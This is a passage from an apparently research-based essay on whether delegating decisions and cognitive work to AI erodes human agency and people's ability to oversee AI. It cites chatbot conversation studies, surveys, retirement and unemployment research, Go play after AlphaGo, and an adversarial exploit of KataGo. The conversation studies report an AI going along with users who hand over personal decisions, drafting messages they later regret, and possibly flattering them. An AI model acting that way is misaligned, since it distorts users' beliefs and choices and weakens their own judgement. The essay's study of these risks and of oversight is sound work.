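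To oversee the aquifer plan, the council would need someone who could name an early sign of trouble, such as falling water levels in distant wells, measure it with instruments the AI doesn't control, and say how far the levels could fall before the town had to stop pumping. That person wouldn't need to be able to design the plan. The healthcare operator learned on the job to judge the software's checks, because failures kept exposing the bad ones. The aquifer's overseers might have no such failures to learn from until it was too late to change the plan.

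## Delegated decisions: conversation records and surveys

People can hand over a decision while keeping every skill they need to make it. Someone who writes well may still ask an AI what to say to an estranged brother and send the answer unchanged. Records of conversations with chatbots provide the most direct evidence of how often this happens. Surveys record what workers, experts and companies believe or say about it.

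### How to recognize a decision someone has given away

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, a resident is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince the resident that the land is scrub when endangered species live there. It could get the facts right but pressure the resident into putting the economy above wildlife. Or a busy resident who wants to save the forest could have the AI write a public comment that fails to say so.

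This definition is narrower than the agency in premise 4. The resident who sent the bad comment could still write a good one tomorrow. Under it, a sailor who has forgotten how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost nothing that matters. Someone could also see the facts clearly, act on their own values, and live in a town that ignores what they say. The study is therefore about whether people use the say they have, not how much they have.

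A chat record rarely reveals what a person deeply values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort beliefs, values or actions. A doctor has similar potential because a patient depends on the doctor for both treatment and an understanding of the illness, but a good doctor uses it in the patient's interest. For actions, the study rated asking "should I send this now?" as mild, regularly asking the AI what to do about significant matters as moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life as severe.

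### What the conversations contained

The conversations took place on Anthropic's consumer site over one week in December 2025. A small Claude model first filtered out conversations where the question rarely arises, such as requests for help with code, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers could see patterns without reading private chats. Anthropic reports approximate rates.

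| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The bottom row matters most for premise 1. Very few people hand over their decisions completely, but regularly asking the AI what to do is the most common of the moderate patterns, at just under 1% of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be almost 900,000, though some would involve the same people.

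The rate also varied widely by topic. Software development came up in about 40% of conversations and almost never raised the problem. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential of some kind. One group of users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a single conversation, and the AI supplied the wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. In the most extreme cases, people asked whether to shower or eat first.

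Signs of actual harm were rarer. In about 1 conversation in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values on the AI's advice. Typically they had sent a message the AI drafted and later regretted it, and some wrote "It wasn't me." In about 1 in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. These figures probably miss many cases, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to tell the AI.

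The rates of potential could be too high, however. In tests, the AI's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts rating a moderate case as severe as agreement. Severe cases are also rare, so even a small error rate could inflate their number. If the AI wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the reported severe cases of distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

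Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product, Claude, and it also used Claude to do the rating. Anthropic has an interest in finding a low rate, and Claude might miss flattery of a kind it would produce itself. But outsiders don't have these records, and the paper reports several results awkward for the company. It also publishes the rating instructions, so other developers could run the same test on their own chatbots.

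Two gaps matter more for the loss argument. The study doesn't compare chatbots with people, and friends also take sides in a break-up and tell people what to text. It also covers only personal use of a chatbot, while premise 1 is largely about delegating technical work. If the town's engineers asked an AI to plan the pumping schedule, the first filter would probably discard the conversation as technical.

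### Why people like it

People asked the AI "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer. The AI seldom pushed them. Anthropic describes them as giving up their judgement voluntarily while Claude went along with it.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. But users who had adopted false beliefs still approved, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

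The paper acknowledges that part of the explanation may be that people simply like having someone else decide, as a defender of delegation could argue. But the drop in approval suggests that some people like it only until they see the consequences. Approval at the time is therefore poor evidence on premise 4, for the council's aquifer vote as much as for a text message.

Ratings like these could also shape future AI if developers train on them. To test this, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to get the AI to take over a decision and generated 32 answers to each. They picked the answers scored highest by a model that Anthropic had trained to rate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This made little difference to how often the AI took over, so training of this kind apparently neither fixes the problem nor makes it much worse.

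In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase. The cause could still be a change in who leaves ratings. As AI makes fewer simple mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase was spread over several months. The trend is in the direction premise 1 predicts, but it is weak evidence that people in general are delegating more of their decisions.

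### What workers and clinicians report

Researchers can use surveys to study thinking that chat records don't show. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed knowledge workers who used AI in their jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. This fits the worry that trust replaces judgement, but people may also trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought. The workers were also describing their own effort, which people can misjudge, just as METR's software developers misjudged their speed.

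In a 2026 survey, 70% of US nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing their skills. That result is much clearer than the mixed findings from colonoscopy studies, which measured doctors' actual performance. The fear is not evidence that skills have declined, but it could help prevent a decline, since people who expect to get worse have a reason to practise and to accept regular tests without AI.

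### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 risks, each rating only those they knew about. One risk was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people handing key decisions to AI, feeling disempowered or becoming mentally weaker. In total, 127 of the experts claimed expertise in it.

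For each risk, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were by 2030 if nobody took new measures against it. Loss of agency was not among the five most severe risks, so it averaged at most 3.44 out of 5, the fifth-highest score. Dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for first at 3.49. Loss of agency was also outside the top five when experts named the three risks that worried them most. Still, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. A catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

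These probabilities may be too high. Specialists tend to give higher estimates for extreme outcomes than forecasters with accurate records do, and specialists who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

But the ranking may understate this risk. The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to rights or democracy. A healthy, prosperous town whose council approves whatever the AI proposes would score very low on it, and a loss that takes a generation would not show up by 2030. Overreliance on AI, a related risk, ranked 20th for severity but 8th among the experts' main worries, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that the scale may have missed part of what concerned the experts.

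The experts were more worried about AI concentrating power in a few hands, which was in the top five on both lists. In their written comments on loss of agency, they disagreed about the remedy. One expert held users mainly responsible and wanted them to learn to think critically before delegating. Another feared that society would come to depend too heavily on millions of interacting AI agents to switch them off, in which case careful users would make little difference.

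### What large companies say

In *Unmitigated?*, the same team (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of these risks. Of the top 100 companies, 41 acknowledged that AI could discriminate against people, but only 4 acknowledged the loss of human agency. All four were in the information sector, which includes software, telecoms and media. The team estimates that 0.4% of the top 1,000 companies acknowledge the loss of human agency.

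It is harder to find out what companies do about the risk. Of the top 100, 71 described some action against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk an action was meant to address. A bank might have staff review every loan application that its AI refuses, which protects customers' ability to challenge a decision, without mentioning agency. Companies may therefore be acting on the risk despite the low figure, but investors and regulators can't tell from public documents which ones are keeping people in charge. Companies also tend to report risks to their own finances, whereas the public would bear most of the harm from lost agency. The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew it.

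### When delegation gives people more say

All this evidence comes from looking for losses of agency, but delegation can also increase it. Suppose a resident wants to challenge a water bill, can't afford a lawyer and writes badly. An AI that drafts the complaint does all the cognitive work, yet the resident can now dispute a decision they would otherwise have had to accept. By the standard in Sharma and colleagues, nothing has gone wrong as long as the complaint expresses what the resident means.

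There is some evidence for such gains. The healthcare operator whom Ferris and Bonilla studied could run software they couldn't have written alone, and the least experienced customer-support agents gained most from AI's suggestions. Both cases involve work, where people can see fairly quickly whether the help was good.

The evidence on personal advice is less encouraging. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained conversation with AI, and neither found lasting benefits for well-being. The researchers didn't count the conversations that left people better informed or more able to act, so their own records can't show whether the advice was beneficial overall. About 97% of conversations about law and government had no moderate or severe potential for distortion, but that doesn't mean the advice helped.

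The people who could gain most from AI advice may also face the greatest risk. About a quarter of conversations with signs of moderate or severe dependence on AI came from people who had nobody else to turn to or had rejected the help available. Without AI, they might get no advice at all. But signs of distorted beliefs and actions were more common when users were vulnerable or dependent on the AI.

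To measure both effects, researchers could offer an AI adviser to a random half of a group of people whose benefit claims had been refused, then compare how many in each half appealed and how many won. They could also ask each person to explain, without the AI, what they had asked for and why. If more people appealed and could explain their case, the AI would have given them more say. If more people won but couldn't explain what they had argued, they would be better off but no more able to challenge the next decision alone.

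## How people live and learn when their effort is not needed

Many people have lived on an income without a job, and chess and Go players have spent years practising skills at which machines beat them. Their experience is the nearest real test of the abundance argument, because nobody has yet lived in a town where AI does all the cognitive work.

### Retirement and memory

Retirees have plenty of free time and, in rich countries, usually a secure income. But people with failing memories may retire early, so retirees could do worse on memory tests even if retirement did them no harm.

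In *Mental Retirement*, Rohwedder and Willis (2009) used pension rules to get around this problem. Governments don't set pension ages based on people's memory, so differences in those ages between countries work a little like an experiment. Rohwedder and Willis compared people aged 60 to 64 in the United States, England and 11 other European countries. An interviewer read out ten nouns and asked people to recall them immediately and again about five minutes later, for a maximum score of 20.

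The trend across countries implies that a country where everybody that age could draw an early pension would have 52 percentage points more people out of work than one where nobody could, and an average score 3.6 words lower. If pensions affect memory only by getting people to stop working, retirement lowers the score by $3.6 / 0.523 \approx 6.9$ words. The main estimate, which also uses the age for a full pension, is 4.7 words. This is a very large effect, nearly 1.5 standard deviations, since the average person recalled just under 10 words.

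The estimated harm from retirement is probably far too large. It is almost twice the decline in reasoning and memory between the ages of 20 and 60, which is about 0.8 standard deviations in research cited by Rohwedder and Willis. *Mental retirement and schooling* (Bingley and Martinello, 2013) provides part of the explanation. Pension ages vary with how long people went to school, and schooling affects memory in old age, so leaving schooling out of the analysis makes retirement look more harmful than it is.

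Later studies disagree about whether retirement helps or harms cognition. White, Arp and Coe (2025), in *Retirement and Cognitive Function in Later Life*, report that most studies found either no effect or a harmful one, while a few found benefits for people leaving manual or skilled trades. In a draft of that review, Coe, Arp and White (2025) note that studies with better controls were more likely to find no effect. *Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function* (2025) also used pension ages, in 19 countries, and found that retirees recalled 1.3 more words than people still at work. Arnhold (2026), in *Retirement Effects on Cognitive Functioning*, studied 25,876 Europeans and found that retiring harmed the memory of men from full-time, less complex jobs but helped the memory of women from full-time, more complex ones. Those women's memory still got worse the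 longer they were retired.

*Retirement and cognitive abilities* (Bergschneider, Kottmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a German reform that raised the earliest pension age for younger women from 60 to 63, which avoids comparing countries. Each extra year of retirement lowered scores on tests of memory and quick thinking by about 13% of a standard deviation. If these effects add up, three years would move an average woman down to about the 35th percentile. Her accumulated knowledge would be unaffected, and she would be less likely to have high blood pressure, depression or sleep problems. Both defenders of abundance and their critics can therefore cite these results.

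Recalling a list of nouns is very different from understanding a water system, so none of this tests premise 2 directly. One of Rohwedder and Willis's explanations, which is more relevant, is that a 50-year-old American who expects to work until 65 may have more reason to keep learning than an Italian who expects to retire at 57. Their data can't separate the effect of expecting to retire early from the effect of a dull retirement. But if they are right, the town's last engineers might stop learning years before AI replaced them.

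### Losing the wage or losing the work

Unemployment takes away income, status and useful work at the same time. In the early 1930s researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. Of its 478 families, 367 lived entirely on unemployment benefit (Beaumont, 1934). According to the history site Migrant Knowledge (2020), the researchers took life histories from 62 people and collected time sheets from 80.

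The unemployed in Marienthal had all day to read and take part in politics, but they did less of both. The psychologist Robert McMurry reported that subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper, which was not easy reading, fell by 60% between 1929 and 1931. One local political leader used to know each issue thoroughly but now glanced at it and threw it away. The unemployed could buy the paper for little more than half a US cent, and Paul Lazarsfeld, who led the research, wrote that people ignored newspapers they got for nothing and left political organizations that charged them no dues. Price didn't stop them, but poverty and worry may have left them with little interest in politics, so Marienthal is better evidence about free time without money than about abundance.

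Ninety years later, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in the municipality that includes Marienthal. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs, randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months earlier, and surveyed everyone before the second group began work. On a scale from 0 to 1, well-being averaged 0.73 in the group with jobs and 0.58 in the group still waiting. An index of what people get from work, including activity, company, recognition and money, was 0.68 for those with jobs and 0.57 for those waiting. Symptoms of depression and sense of social status were about the same in both groups. Nobody who was offered a job after the preparatory training turned it down, although they could have stayed on benefits.

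The jobs also raised average income from €888 to €1,280 a month, and the largest gain on any part of the index was relief from financial strain. Gains in structured time and shared purpose were small enough to be due to chance, and only about 43 people answered these questions. The trial is good evidence that a decent job helps unemployed people, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the work rather than the pay.

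Kasy and Lehner cite an experiment that does separate work from money. Hussam and colleagues (2022) studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, paying some to work and giving others the same amount without requiring work. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than the money alone did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This suggests people can miss work itself. But the refugees had little else to do, whereas the townspeople would have sport, music, travel and one another.

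Lottery winners have the opposite experience, because they gain money and can keep their jobs. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Other research found that Swedish winners cut their earnings only modestly. Extra money doesn't seem to make people miserable, but most of these winners kept working, so their experience doesn't show what life without work is like.

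A large American cash trial run by the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. Those who got the larger sum worked one or two hours less a week and spent more time on leisure, but on average they did not invest significantly more in education. Their stress fell and their mental health improved at first, but both effects faded after the first year.

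| Case | Income | Useful work | How it differs from full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirees | Usually lower but secure | Ends after a career | They learned their skills at work, and younger people still run things |
| Marienthal in the 1930s | Collapses | Ends | People are poor, and others elsewhere still have jobs |
| Marienthal job guarantee | Rises | Begins again | People gain work instead of losing it |
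| Refugee experiment | The same with or without work | Begins for some | Camps offer few other things to do |
| Lottery winners and cash recipients | Rises | Mostly continues | Other people still need their work |

No case combines plenty of money with a society in which nobody has useful work. In such a society, people might not lose status by being unemployed, since all their neighbours would be too. They could still miss being useful, as the refugees did, and money would not replace that.

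### Chess and Go after the machines won

Computers overtook the best chess players in 1997 and the best Go players in 2016, but people kept playing both games. By 2025, Chess.com had more than 200 million registered accounts, though many of their owners rarely play.

Professional Go players also got better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. It used the Go program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's choice. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 and other strong programs became available.

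Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier, and they got better at it. Before AI, a move that took a game into a new sequence scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09.

Players could have achieved some of this by memorizing the computer's moves, but Shin and colleagues found that quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. By move 21, 99% of games had entered a new sequence, so players couldn't have memorized the right replies, yet quality also rose between moves 21 and 50. Players even responded better when an opponent made a move the computer wouldn't have made. The study had no comparison group without AI and covered only the first 60 moves of each game. Still, the timing and these tests make it likely that players learned something general from AI.

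They can do this without being able to match the program. A player chooses a move, and the program shows how much the move reduced the chance of winning and what would have been better. If the player doesn't see why, they can try the reply they had in mind and watch the program defeat it. The program doesn't need to explain anything in words, because the player can test one idea after another and see each result within seconds. Bainbridge's plant operators needed this kind of feedback.

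Go is therefore a counterexample to the broadest version of premise 2, in which people stop understanding whatever machines do better. But Go professionals still had a reason to improve, because they play for prizes against other people, who aren't allowed to use AI during games. People who run waterworks have no such competition to motivate them. Even in Go, not everyone stayed motivated. Lee Sedol, the champion AlphaGo beat, said the match made him realize he had to study more, but he retired three years later, saying that even the best human player could no longer be the best.

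Becoming a better Go player doesn't make someone able to oversee a Go program, but a strong amateur has exposed a serious flaw in one. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games, without a computer's help during play, by using a weakness that researchers had found by training another AI to attack it. This is encouraging for defenders of delegation, because people found a fault in a system that plays far better than they do. But Pelrine was also an AI researcher, anyone could download KataGo and attack it as often as they liked, and a lost game showed beyond doubt that something was wrong.

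### What people do with a free day

Professional Go players were devoted to the game before AI arrived, but most people with free time don't take up anything so demanding. Coe and colleagues report that American retirees aged 65 to 74 have nearly seven hours of leisure a day, and that people in this age group watch television for about four. Bertrand Russell blamed passive amusements on tiredness from work, but that can't be the main reason among retirees. Age and poor health may explain some of the television watching.

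*What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that free time doesn't give people serious interests. Following Aristotle, it treats leisure as something people have to learn, through education and practice among others who already do it well. People who already read will read more if they have more time, but people who don't read won't start just because they've lost their jobs. The share of US adults who read a book for pleasure fell from 61% in 1992 to 48.5% in 2022, when the typical reader finished two books. More than half of adults do something artistic, but only 2% centre their lives on it. About 20% of young people follow politics closely and take part in ways beyond voting.

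The essay argues that people have to form these habits early, before the chance to do so "closes". It cites research in which attitudes formed by late adolescence explained a third of the differences in how much people read forty years later. This is weak evidence, because two-thirds of the differences remain unexplained and family background or temperament could account for some of the link. The essay's author also runs an organization that teaches serious discussion, and so has an interest in the conclusion.

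The evidence better supports the more modest claim that time alone isn't enough. In Marienthal, people had more time and read less. In the American cash trial, people spent more time on leisure but did not study significantly more on average. Even the Go players fit this pattern, since they had trained seriously for years before they had AI to learn from. A town that wanted its residents to use their leisure well would probably have to teach them how, starting with children who had never seen anyone work.

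### Whether hobbyists could be the overseers

Even if the town does this well and is full of keen amateurs, it might have nobody who could check the aquifer plan, because people choose hobbies they enjoy. Checking a water system mostly means reading records in which nothing is wrong, with none of the competition that chess offers. People who take up hydrology may still prefer studying underground rivers to learning about pump maintenance.

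A rough calculation shows how many people it would take. Suppose a country of 50 million adults wants 1,000 people who can find a serious fault in its water systems. Assume that 1 in 20 of those who study the subject for pleasure gets that good, and that half of those keep in practice on a real plant and are available when the country needs them. If $N$ is the number of checkers, $P$ the adult population, $q$ the share of hobbyists who become competent and $r$ the share of those who stay in practice and available, the share of adults who must take up the hobby is

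$$s = \frac{N}{P\,q\,r} = \frac{1{,}000}{50{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.5} = 0.0008$$

That is 40,000 people, or one adult in 1,250, which seems achievable. But the country also depends on sewage treatment, power grids, drug factories, payment software and other systems. If it has 100 such fields and each hobbyist studies one, it needs 4 million hobbyists, or 8% of adults. If 2% of adults centre their lives on art, as in the United States, that is only 1 million people, too few even if they all gave up art for one of these fields. People devoted to sport or gardening would have to switch too. A country with 5 million adults would need the same 4 million hobbyists, or 80% of its adults, unless it could share checkers with its neighbours.

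These figures depend heavily on how many hobbyists become competent. Someone can enjoy chess or hydrology for a lifetime without getting much better at it. Go players improved because they could test their ideas immediately, which hobbyists studying an aquifer can't do.

Hobbyists also need access to the plant. Anyone can download a Go program and look for weaknesses, but a water company has good reasons not to let strangers experiment with its pumps or study its security. Without access, hobbyists could comment on the published plan but couldn't check whether the instruments it relies on were accurate.

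Better training and guaranteed access would greatly reduce the number of people needed. If half of those who took up a subject became competent, and all of them kept in practice on real systems, the country would need only 2,000 people per field. For 100 fields, that is 200,000 people, or 0.4% of adults. A popular hobby could supply them, but the country would have to open its plants to them, test them regularly, and find a way to keep them checking after they got bored, so it might be simpler to pay them.
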